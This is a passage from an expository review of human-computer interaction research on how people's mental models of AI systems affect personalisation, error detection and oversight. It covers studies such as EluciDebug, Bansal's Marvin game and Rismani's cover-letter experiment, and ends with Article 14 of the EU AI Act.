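| Lesson and satisfaction | p = 0.129 |
| Final soundness and satisfaction | R² = 0.02, p = 0.272 |
| Improvement and satisfaction | R² = 0.06, p = 0.053 |
| Improvement and whether the effort seemed worthwhile | R² = 0.07, p = 0.041 |
| Improvement and number of adjustments, taught group | r = 0.39, p = 0.031 |
| Improvement and number of adjustments, untaught group | r = 0.01, p = 0.952 |
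| Improvement and time spent | r = −0.27, p = 0.032 |
| Number of adjustments and satisfaction | r = −0.13, p = 0.293 |
| Whether the effort seemed worthwhile and satisfaction | r = 0.73, p < 0.001 |

The first row is the best test of whether teaching helps, because the lesson was the only thing Kulesza and colleagues assigned at random. It shows no significant benefit. If they subtracted the groups in the same order as in their other comparisons, the untaught listeners were slightly more satisfied on average.

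The paper's abstract is more favourable. According to the abstract, the people whose mental models improved most were "significantly more likely to make the recommender operate to their satisfaction". But the direct test of improvement against satisfaction fell just short of significance, and improvement accounted for only 6% of the variation in satisfaction. Improvement was significantly related to whether the effort seemed worthwhile, where it accounted for 7% of the variation.

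With nine tests, some results can look significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by nine, which gives about 0.006. Only the result in the last row meets this stricter threshold, and it merely shows that people who were happy with their playlists also thought the effort was worthwhile.

Kulesza and colleagues argue that the logs support their view. People who improved more spent less time, and those in the taught group also made more adjustments, which the researchers take as a sign of efficiency. But they counted skipping to the next song and looking up a song's features as adjustments, and they included listening in the time. Someone who disliked the station might also skip a lot and leave early.

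The adjustments may also have improved people's understanding, rather than the other way round. Kulesza and colleagues reply that the untaught group should then have shown the same relationship. However, with about 30 people in each group, the two groups' correlations do not differ significantly (p is about 0.13). Perhaps, too, only people who had been taught knew enough to learn from their adjustments.

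The improvement score is also hard to interpret because it depends on where a person started. A listener who rises from −6 to 4 improves by 10 points, while one who scores 14 on both days improves by none, despite understanding the system much better throughout. A low first score on a six-question test can also be bad luck, and people who were unlucky the first time will tend to improve without learning anything. Improvement was more closely related to satisfaction than final soundness was, but part of that relationship may come from people who started low.

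The lesson may still have been useful. AuPair's library had only about 5,300 artists, compared with over 80,000 on the commercial service Pandora, and one participant praised the system but wanted more music. Knowing to use the word "Merseybeat" won't help if the library has hardly any Merseybeat. A modest benefit could also easily have gone unnoticed among 62 people.

The lesson may have made people more confident with computers. Scores on a questionnaire about using unfamiliar software rose for 22 of the 30 taught listeners and 16 of the 32 untaught ones. Kulesza and colleagues report a significant effect (p = 0.011), but they tested whether the share of taught listeners whose scores rose differed from half. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.06. The taught listeners did not find the system more demanding to use. They tended to complain that it was "simplistic"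 or "annoying", while the untaught listeners called it "confusing" and "overwhelming".

Later papers have cited the study for more than it found. The 2015 paper by Kulesza's group cites it as evidence that people with better mental models have more control over a system. The only such link the study found was that people whose models improved more had a higher opinion of the result.

### Correcting an explanation word by word

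*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) replaced the human teacher with on-screen explanations. In explanatory debugging, the system shows the user the reasons for a prediction, and the user corrects those reasons. The explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming people. Users should be able to act on them directly and undo any change. The system should take every correction into account and show its effect, however small.

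EluciDebug, which was built on these principles, looked like an email program and sorted messages about hockey and baseball into folders. It displayed the words it used to sort them, with a bar showing each word's importance for each topic. Users could add or remove words, drag the bars to change a word's importance, or label whole messages. Arrows then showed how the program's confidence had changed, and a grey background marked messages that had switched topic.

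The program used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence:

Pr(topic | message) is proportional to Pr(topic) × Pr(word 1 | topic) × Pr(word 2 | topic) × …

Pr(topic) is the share of labelled messages in that topic's folder. The program estimates the probability of each word from the labelled messages:

Pr(word | topic) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in the topic's messages, and p is a number of imaginary extra appearances. The sums run over all the words the program uses. Normally p is 1, so a word that has not yet appeared still has a probability above zero. When a user drags a bar up, EluciDebug increases p.

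Suppose the program uses four words, and the two folders contain equal numbers of messages.

| Word | Appearances in hockey messages | Appearances in baseball messages |
|---|---|---|
| goal | 1 | 1 |
| player | 7 | 9 |
| pitcher | 0 | 5 |
| season | 8 | 1 |

Each topic has 16 real appearances and 4 imaginary ones, so both denominators are 20. A new message contains "goal" and "player". For hockey, the program multiplies 2/20 by 8/20 and gets 0.04. For baseball, it multiplies 2/20 by 10/20 and gets 0.05. The probability of hockey is therefore 0.04/0.09, or 44%, so the program puts the message in the baseball folder.

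Ana knows that "goal" suggests hockey, so she raises the hockey bar for that word until p is 5. The hockey denominator is now 24, and the program multiplies 6/24 by 8/24 to get 0.083. The probability of hockey rises to 62.5%, and the message moves to hockey. Labelling the message as hockey would also have helped, but it would not have shown the program that "goal" was the word that mattered, so the program would have counted "player" as evidence for hockey too.

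Ana's correction also lowers the probability of "player" in hockey from 40% to 33%, because the hockey probabilities share a denominator. A message that mentions players but not goals is now a little more likely to be classified as baseball. She would need a fairly good structural model to expect this.

If Ana later labels hundreds of messages, F will grow and her four extra appearances of "goal" would normally count for less. EluciDebug therefore increased p in proportion to F, so that a correction kept its influence.

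### Half an hour of hockey and baseball

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people, none with more than introductory programming experience, 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The program began with five labelled messages on each topic, and 1,185 unlabelled ones were available.

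The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the program finds most of the messages on a topic and includes few others. They calculated it twice, once with the limited list of words each person's program was using and once with every word in the messages the person had labelled.

| Average per person | Full version | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
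| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | not possible |
| F1 with the limited word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

With the limited list, each action in the full version improved F1 by 0.34 percentage points, about twice as much as in the version that only allowed labelling (0.16). But labelling is quick, and people who could only label got through almost four times as many messages. With every word included, their programs were the most accurate of all. The limited list also put them at a disadvantage because their programs could use only ten words at a time, while the average user of the full version had about 36 by the end.

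Word-by-word correction is most useful when examples are scarce. Kulesza and colleagues describe an engineer who wants to separate a coworker's emails about a hockey pool from his emails about work. By the time she has enough examples to train a filter, the hockey season may be over.

The scores for understanding also need some caution. In the test, people saw three short training messages and explained how the program would classify twelve others. About three quarters of the difference between the groups came from words with no obvious connection to a topic, where the full-version group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8. During the test, the full-version group had a sheet showing the program's important words, like the display they had used, so their scores partly reflect what they could read off the sheet. Neither group understood that the number of messages in each folder also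 affected predictions (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8), although EluciDebug had shown this in every explanation.

People who understood their program better also tended to make it more accurate (ρ = 0.28, p = 0.013). But this correlation pools both groups, and the full-version group had better controls as well as better explanations. The controls could have improved the programs even if nobody had learned anything. Researchers would need a group with the word controls but no explanations to separate the effect of the controls from that of the explanations.

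Naive Bayes also makes correction unusually easy, because each word has its own number for the user to change. Neural networks are not as simple to correct, so *LIMEADE* (2020) lets the user give advice in the same terms as the explanation. The program then turns the advice into artificial training examples and retrains the network on them.

### How sensible corrections do harm

A correction that fixes the case a user is looking at can make the system worse on others. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of this with ten graduate students who acted as information analysts. The students collected news about school shootings and food contamination with YourNews, a program that built a list of keywords from the articles each person opened and ranked new articles by how well they matched the list.

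For one topic, students could see their list of words, remove some and add others, and the ranking changed immediately. For the other topic, the list was hidden. An earlier study by Waern found that users improved poor profiles but usually harmed good ones. Waern's users could not see the effect of each change immediately, and Ahn and colleagues hoped that students who could would do better.

In the second session, recommendations were less relevant when students could edit the word list. On average, about 71% of the top 20 were relevant, compared with over 90% when the list was hidden. Of the articles students chose for their reports, 75% were relevant instead of 87%. One student removed 15 words and added one, and only 30% of that student's top recommendations were relevant. Two students who left their lists unchanged had 94% and 100%.

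The student with 15 removals already had the worst recommendations early in the session, so bad results may have prompted the editing, but the recommendations got even worse afterwards. Ahn and colleagues also estimate that removing a word did about four times as much damage as adding one, but they fitted lines to only five people per topic, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

The students may have been trying to solve a problem that editing keywords could not fix. YourNews often recommended new versions of stories they had already read, and Ahn and colleagues suspect that some edits were attempts to avoid these. A student tired of stories about contaminated spinach might delete "spinach", but that would also make YourNews less likely to recommend the next report on where the contamination came from. The keywords described an article's topic, not whether it contained anything new,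 so a student who understood them would have known that no change to them would help.

The immediate feedback did not reveal the damage either. Students rated the editable version slightly higher overall, though the difference was not significant. It is much harder to notice that a better article is missing than to judge a recommended one at a glance.

Machine-learning experience does not necessarily prevent such mistakes. In Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, 25 people who had studied or built machine-learning models tried to improve a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The program had learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and phrases. Participants saw 56 words one at a time and decided whether to keep each one. The screen showed how the program would score on another 100 reviews with and without that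 word.

Participants removed about 28 words each. Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews whose scores they could see, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews they never saw. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the experiment is clearer evidence of no improvement than of harm.

This is overfitting, in which a change fits the accidental details of a small sample and fails on new cases. Including or excluding a single word appeared to change the score by four or five percentage points on average. Much of this effect was probably due to chance, since one word among thousands should seldom matter so much. People who kept the changes that raised the score were therefore partly selecting for chance results.

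They also relied on their own sense of language. A word's emotional strength influenced their decisions about three times as much as the displayed score did. A separate group of 100 crowd workers, not chosen for knowledge of machine learning, weighed the two in much the same way. The program could already learn from its examples that "awful" suggests a bad review, and participants couldn't see how each word worked in combination with thousands of others.

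Wu and colleagues then simulated such decisions in 97,200 runs with different data, methods and strategies. They again found no reliable overall benefit, and editing was more likely to make the program worse when the program had more training data.

The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement with the EluciDebug experiment, where the program started with only ten messages. Someone who knows about hockey can add a lot to a program that has seen "goal" twice, but the same advice adds little once the program has seen the word in hundreds of messages, and it may override something useful the program has learned. Waern's finding that users improve poor profiles and harm good ones fits this pattern.

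An explanation can even encourage users to count the same evidence twice. Suppose Ana sees a tall bar for "season", concludes that the word must be important and drags the bar higher. The bar was already tall because of the training messages, so her change adds no new information and gives those messages too much weight.

### When giving feedback lowers trust

Correcting a system can also change what people believe about it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had people work with a simulated system that detected objects in images. Those who gave it feedback came to trust it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response.

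Correcting a system can lower people's trust in it, probably because they have to look for its mistakes and spend time on each one, while correct outputs need no action and are easier to forget. Lower trust can help if people had trusted the system too much. But people whose trust falls while the system is improving have missed the improvement, and may stop using the system just as their corrections begin to work.

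EluciDebug's arrows were meant to make such changes visible. Its users rated its helpfulness 4.8 out of 6, while the labels-only group rated theirs 4.3. The comparison tested the whole design, so it can't show whether the arrows caused the difference.

Designers can't easily avoid the problem by removing the controls. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations with and without the chance to give feedback. When the model was poor, people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback became frustrated, though the results were different for a better model.

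The effect on trust may also depend on the kind of task. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports that the task's subjectivity makes a difference. Whether a song suits a listener's mood has no right answer, unlike whether a photograph contains a dog, so the 2020 result may be a poor guide to music recommenders like AuPair.

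### Fitting the agent to the user

Designers can try to make a system work as people expect instead of teaching people how it works. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu tested this in *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025), using chatbots that answered questions about business travel, such as whether an employer would pay for a taxi.

They first asked 63 people what they expected of such a chatbot. The answers conflicted, so no single fixed design could have matched them all. Some people thought they should write as they would to a person, while others planned to type keywords. Some expected an immediate answer, while others expected a series of questions.

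Each person then used one of three chatbots for three tasks. The first returned a single answer to each question. The second led everyone through a fixed series of questions. The third, an adaptive chatbot, used a language model to infer from the first message whether the person had a specific question or needed guidance, then asked only the follow-up questions it needed. All three drew their answers from the same prepared texts, so the adaptive chatbot could not invent a rule about expenses.

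| | Single answer | Fixed questions | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that reached the right answer | 57% | 46% | 81% |
| Average number of turns | 2.3 | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 2.83 | 3.15 | 3.38 |

The adaptive chatbot was significantly more successful than either of the others. Differences in trust and usability were not significant.

The mismatches caused trouble. Among people using the single-answer chatbot, those who had expected answers tailored to their situation succeeded less often than those who had not. Afterwards, users of this chatbot had largely stopped believing that they could ask a vague question and get help clarifying it, with agreement falling by 2.19 points on a five-point scale.

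Users of the adaptive chatbot did not significantly change their beliefs about it. Vanderlyn and colleagues see this as a sign that the chatbot met users' expectations. It also means that people can get better results from a system without learning anything about it. That is fine for a simple task, such as asking about a taxi receipt, but it leaves users no better prepared for when the chatbot misjudges what they want.

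The adaptation itself may not have produced the better results. The adaptive chatbot used a language model to interpret what people wrote, while the other two used a simpler method that compared the similarity of texts, so it may have succeeded partly because it interpreted the questions more accurately. A fairer test would have given all three chatbots the same language model and varied only how many questions they asked.

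The chatbot also adapted to the wording of a request without measuring the user's mental model. Someone who writes a short, specific question may still hold false beliefs about the system. Vanderlyn and colleagues cite earlier research that found adaptation can damage the partnership between people and AI when it does not match what users expect.

### Written preferences and memory

Many chatbots now let users write standing instructions, such as "keep answers short", and some also remember details from earlier conversations. Written instructions remove one difficulty that YourNews users faced, because they can express preferences that keywords can't. For example, a reader who is tired of old stories can ask for only new developments instead of deleting the keyword "spinach".

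But it's harder to see what an instruction does. EluciDebug showed the weight of every word and marked each message that a correction had moved. A chatbot user who writes "keep answers short" after one rambling reply sees only the next few answers. If the instruction later removes a necessary warning from an answer about medicines, the user may never know. Wu's participants made the same mistake when they chose corrections that suited the cases they could see but also affected many others. The keyword and labelling experiments can't show how often this happens with chatbots, which may interpret an instruction sensibly and make exceptions.

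A chatbot's memory can also change its behavior when the user hasn't tried to correct it. If Ana asks for vegetarian recipes because a friend is coming to dinner, the chatbot may go on suggesting them for months. She can fix this easily, without understanding next-word prediction, if she knows that the chatbot has stored her request and where to delete it. If she thinks the chatbot has a built-in preference for vegetarian food, she may argue with it in every new conversation.

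A user's general idea of a chatbot may also affect what they try to teach it. In a 2019 study by Kim and Lim, which Vanderlyn and colleagues summarize, people taught new behaviour to a simulated personal assistant. Some thought of the assistant in technical terms and others in social ones, and this greatly influenced what they tried to teach and how.

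## Does a sounder model help people catch a system's mistakes?

People personalizing a recommender need to know what to change, whereas people trying to catch a system's mistakes have to decide whether to accept each output. For that, they most need to know when the system is likely to be wrong (its error boundary). It is less clear whether knowing how the system works also helps them notice when it fails. The lesson that gave listeners a sounder model of a music recommender did not make them significantly more satisfied with their playlists, and a missed error can do far more harm than a dull song.

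### Learning where Marvin fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn from experience which cases an AI system gets wrong. In their game, set on an assembly line, players judged whether objects of various shapes, sizes and colours were defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and players could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so players had to learn when Marvin was wrong if they wanted to earn much. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so that players could not rely on prior knowledge of the task.

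Players made better choices as the game went on. In one player's game, Marvin failed on every small circle. She lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, but she kept accepting its answers for small blue ones. After more losses, she learned that it failed on the blue circles too. She then made a mistake on another red one, and it took her about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Until then her mental model was too narrow. A model that is too broad, such as "Marvin fails on all small objects", is also wrong but costs less, because each needless check gives up 4 cents while each accepted mistake loses 16.

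Some boundaries were easier to learn than others. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong on every object that fitted the pattern and right on all the others. In two other versions it was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted, and players still tended to choose correctly by the end, although they found it harder to trust Marvin when it was right. In the hardest version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not, and the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to half throughout.

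The payoffs may explain part of this last result. In the hardest version, accepting Marvin's answer outside the pattern earned 4 cents 85% of the time and lost 16 cents 15% of the time, for an average gain of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Players who gave up on Marvin altogether in the hardest version therefore lost little.

Each version had 25 players. The results probably overstate how well people learn, because Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying, and because players found out immediately whether each choice was right, which few people do at work.

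*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a similar finding from a battle game. The researchers made an AI player stop attacking and walk towards the enemy in specific situations, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the person had an odd number of marines. People who understood the AI better made better choices about when to use it. They could also prevent some of these failures, for instance by luring enemies out of the bottom left quarter. However, good players may be better both at working out such conditions and at winning.

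Both papers conclude that people can work better with a simpler, more predictable system, even if it is less accurate. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared how well people handle different patterns of error.

### What knowledge of the boundary is worth

With Bansal's payoffs, a player who thinks that Marvin has a probability p of being right should accept its answer if

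4p − 16(1 − p) > 0

which means p must be above 0.8.

Suppose Ana approves amounts that a program has read from invoices, and her payoffs are the same. The program has misread 10 of her 100 invoices. All 10 are among the 20 handwritten ones, which she can recognize at a glance.

| What Ana does | Invoices accepted | Mistakes accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 | 200 |
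| Checks the 20 handwritten invoices | 80 | 0 | 320 |
| Checks 20 printed invoices instead | 80 | 10 | 120 |

The program is right 90% of the time, so accepting everything is better than checking everything, which would earn nothing. But it is right on only half of the handwritten invoices, below the 80% Ana needs, so she gains 120 by checking those.

In the last row, she checks just as many invoices but ends up worse off than if she had checked none. A manager who tells staff to "be more careful" with a program may get this result if the staff don't know where it fails.

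This example doesn't count the time that real checks take. Since 20 checks gain Ana 120, an average of 6 each, they are worth making as long as the time each one takes is worth less than 6 to her.

### When an update moves the boundary

Now suppose the company installs a new version that raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. It reads all the handwritten invoices correctly but misreads 8 printed ones. Ana doesn't know that anything has changed, so she keeps checking the handwritten invoices and accepting the printed ones. She earns 288 from the 72 printed invoices it reads correctly and loses 128 on the 8 it misreads, leaving 160, half of what she earned before.

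A newcomer who accepted everything would earn 240. Ana's knowledge of the old version is wrong for the new one, and she would be better off without it. The Allegheny staff who thought that the type of allegation had no effect on a family's score were in a similar position, since this had been true until 2018.

In a companion study, which *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) summarizes, Bansal's group looked at updates of this kind. They found that people can do worse with a more accurate system if it makes new mistakes where they had learned to trust the old one. To measure the problem, they calculate how much of what the old version got right the new version still gets right:

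compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The old version read 90 of Ana's invoices correctly, and the new one still reads 82 of those correctly, so its compatibility is 82/90, or 91%. Other updates could have reached the same accuracy while still reading more or fewer of those 90 correctly.

| Update (each is 92% accurate) | Compatibility | Ana's earnings |
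|---|---|---|
| Corrects all 10 old mistakes, makes 8 new ones on printed invoices | 91% | 160 |
| Corrects 2 old mistakes, makes no new ones | 100% | 320 |
| Corrects all 10 old mistakes, makes 8 new ones on other handwritten invoices | 91% | 320 |

The first and last updates have the same compatibility, but only the first does any damage, because Ana checks every handwritten invoice anyway. The measure compares two versions of a program and does not account for what the user believes. High compatibility is therefore reassuring, but a low score may not matter to a particular person.

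Developers can raise compatibility by penalizing new mistakes during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) tailored this training to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users.

Telling people what has changed may be simpler. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users "behavior descriptions", which state how well a system performs on particular groups of cases. Telling Ana in one sentence that the new version sometimes misreads printed invoices would help her more than a full account of how it was retrained.

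### Forty-eight cover letters

Bansal's players learned when Marvin failed but not how it worked. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge of how a system works. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter for a customer service job with the help of an AI writing assistant. All had written cover letters before and used English daily, but knew little about AI writing assistants.

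When a writer pressed the Tab key, the assistant used a version of GPT-3.5 to suggest up to five ways to continue the text. Writers could accept one or ignore them all, and could steer the suggestions by typing an instruction in a box. The program inserted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Rismani and colleagues chose these types of mistakes because they are easy to fix and people seldom disagree about them.

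Before writing, a randomly chosen half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions, how the program filters them, and how the writer's text and instructions affect them. Both groups then had 15 minutes to write, or 20 if they asked for more time.

The longer video improved people's structural models. For example, 79% of those who saw it knew that the program filters suggestions before showing them, compared with 21% of the others. Rismani and colleagues expected this group to take more control of the assistant and write better letters.

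| Average | Taught how to use it | Also taught how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Share of the letter that people wrote themselves | 61% | 58% |
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained a mistake | 15% | 23% |
| Agreement that the suggestions were error-free, out of 5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Agreement that the assistant was easy to use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

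The people who understood the assistant better wrote letters with more errors. Grammarly, a program that checks writing, found more problems per word in their letters, by about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). The other group's letters needed about 16 corrections per 1,000 words, or about five in a 300-word letter. If both groups' letters varied by about the same amount, the better-taught group made roughly two more errors per letter. The researchers also rated the letters for relevance, clarity and tone, and found no significant differences.

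The groups did not differ significantly on any of the five measures of control, which were how often people requested, accepted and edited suggestions, how many instructions they gave and how much they wrote themselves. But the editing measure counted only deletions made shortly after a person accepted a suggestion, so it would have missed edits made while proofreading the whole letter at the end.

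Both groups avoided many of the flawed suggestions, but the better-taught group avoided fewer. Two in five suggestions contained a mistake, so a writer who ignored mistakes would have ended up with a flawed suggestion about 40% of the time. The better-taught group did so 23% of the time, and the other group 15%.

### How far to trust the result

With 24 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in errors runs from about 0.1 standard deviations, which is almost nothing, to about 1.25, which is very large. Rismani and colleagues used a one-sided test, although they had predicted a difference in the opposite direction. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.025, so the result is still significant.

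The groups also differed in native language. English was the first language of 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video but only 10 of the 24 who saw the long one, and native speakers may find it easier to spot a wrong verb. When Rismani and colleagues adjusted for language, the groups no longer differed significantly on either measure of how many flawed suggestions people accepted (p = 0.073 and p = 0.132). They do not report the same adjustment for the main result, the errors in the finished letters.

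The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. The researchers ran it to explain a result they had already seen, and they did not correct for running several tests. The groups differed significantly in the number of flawed suggestions accepted per word (p = 0.015), but not in the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed (p = 0.084).

An earlier pilot with eight people had the opposite result. Of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked, 11% contained mistakes, compared with 22% of those accepted by the others. Eight people are too few to show much, but the reversal illustrates how much such figures can vary between small groups.

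The study is therefore reasonable evidence that this lesson did not make people much better at catching mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it made them worse.

The study also provides little evidence about other lessons, because this one taught how the assistant worked and not where it failed. The better-taught writers had a more complete model of the assistant, but neither video's list of topics includes the step in which the program inserted mistakes. The long video explained that the program filters suggestions, which it did by removing duplicates and blocked content, but a viewer could easily have assumed that it removed bad grammar too.

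### An apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern from a much larger set of experiments with a far simpler system. The researchers asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a program that added up a fixed amount for each feature. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while another used eight features. Some people could see the calculation, and others saw only the price. Every version gave the same price for almost all of the apartments, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers had presented the program.

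In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the program would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature calculation guessed the program's predictions best, so they had the soundest models of it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Most people would have done better by following it more, since it was more accurate than they were.

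The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The program added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the calculation had the information to work out why, yet they corrected the price less than people who could not see it (p = 0.003).

The comparison combined everyone who could see a calculation, including those who saw all eight features, who were the worst at predicting the program. It therefore does not quite show that people who can predict a program are worse at catching its mistakes. Seeing the calculation seems to have made people worse at catching mistakes, whether or not they had learned to use it.

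A second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated the price of every apartment before they knew about the program, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, seeing the calculation made no significant difference to how well they corrected the program's mistakes. Perhaps they had already noticed the unusual number of bathrooms when they made their first estimate.

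The fourth experiment tested this idea with 800 people and only the two-feature version. Next to each strange apartment, half of them saw a warning that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who could see the calculation corrected the price less than those who could not, as before. With the warning, both groups corrected more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

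A false belief may even have helped some people in the first two experiments. Those who couldn't see the calculation seem to have assumed that the program would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. Having entered that lower figure, they may have kept their own estimates closer to it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because nobody had to guess the program's prediction in the fourth experiment.

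The researchers found the program's weak point by examining its calculation, which added the same large amount for every extra bathroom, whatever the rest of the apartment was like. They designed the strange apartments around this flaw. Someone who is looking for an error boundary can therefore use a structural model to find part of it. The participants had no particular reason to look for one while they were estimating a dozen prices.

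### Overtrust, distraction or the wrong lesson?

Rismani and colleagues suggest that their lesson may have caused overtrust, because people who had seen how the assistant worked thought it was more competent than it was. The higher ratings for ease of use would fit this explanation, although the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

Too much trust in the system explains other results less well. It should have led people to accept more of the output in general, but the better-taught writers did not accept significantly more suggestions, and people who saw the two-feature calculation did not follow the program more closely on ordinary apartments. Everyone in the writing study noticed mistakes in the suggestions, and both groups, on average, disagreed that the suggestions were error-free. The better-taught writers may have been overconfident in themselves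 rather than in the assistant. One of them reported being able to use the good suggestions and dismiss the bad ones.

Divided attention explains the apartment experiments better. The difference disappeared when a warning told people where to look, even though the warning didn't mention how far to trust the program. People who had the calculation on the screen may have spent less time looking at the apartment.

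This is harder to apply to the writers, because the lesson was over before they began and both groups used the same screen. The lesson may have changed what they paid attention to. People who had learned how their text and instructions shaped the suggestions tended to write somewhat more detailed instructions, and they may have concentrated on content instead of spelling. Or they may have been tired after the longer video. Five of the 24 did not answer correctly when asked whether the assistant relied on AI, while everyone in the other group did. Rismani and colleagues think the five misread the question, which contained a "not", but misreading it would also be a sign of flagging attention.

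The simplest explanation for the lack of benefit is that people learned the wrong thing. A writer doesn't need to know how a language model chooses words to see that a verb is wrong, and knowing this won't help them decide which of the five suggestions to check. Mozannar's lessons on where an AI system did well or badly, by contrast, helped people spot traffic lights, although practice without the written rules helped nearly as much. But irrelevant knowledge alone would not make people do worse, so if the harm in the writing study was real, overtrust or distraction must have contributed.

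Researchers could separate these explanations with four videos of equal length. The first would cover only how to use the assistant, the second would add how it works, the third would instead add what mistakes it makes, and the fourth would cover all three topics more briefly. If teaching people about mistakes helped and teaching them how the assistant works did not, the kind of knowledge would explain the difference. If teaching them how it works still did harm at equal length, tiredness could not be the reason.

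### What European law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and migration. Article 14 covers what the overseers must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the law that includes the changes of July 2026, a company has to supply the system in such a way that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

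- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

"Capacities and limitations" describes a functional model and an error boundary. The list does not require overseers to know how the system produces its output, beyond what they need to interpret it. This is a sensible priority, given the evidence from Bansal's game and the cover letters. The original 2021 proposal, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), went further and required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Nobody, including its developers, could meet that standard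 for a large language model.

The requirement to remain aware of automation bias looks less promising. The writers knew that the assistant made mistakes and still accepted some of them. The physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI still did worse when a chatbot gave them flawed advice. An overseer can know that people over-rely on AI without knowing which output to doubt. The power to override is similarly limited, because an overseer must first suspect a mistake, and may have little time to do so when approving an agent's actions one after another.

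When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control. The second check makes the decision depend less on any one person's understanding of the system, but both people can still make the same mistake if they share a false belief about it.

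These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training, so that employers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but must take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

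One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were not ready. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, noted in December 2025 that the European standard covering human oversight was still in development. Article 14 does not specify how a company should show that an overseer properly understands a system. A company could use a quiz on how the system works, but most of Rismani's better-taught writers would do well on it. The company would learn more by mixing known mistakes into an overseer's ordinary cases and counting how many the overseer catches.

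## What must people understand to direct an agent that works through many steps?

An overseer can reject a wrong X-ray reading or a misspelled sentence before it does any harm. Catching errors in time is harder when a language model works as an agent, because it runs in a loop. The model writes a request to open a file, search the web, run a command or use some other tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until it writes a final reply. One instruction can set off hundreds of these steps, and the user may see only a few of them.

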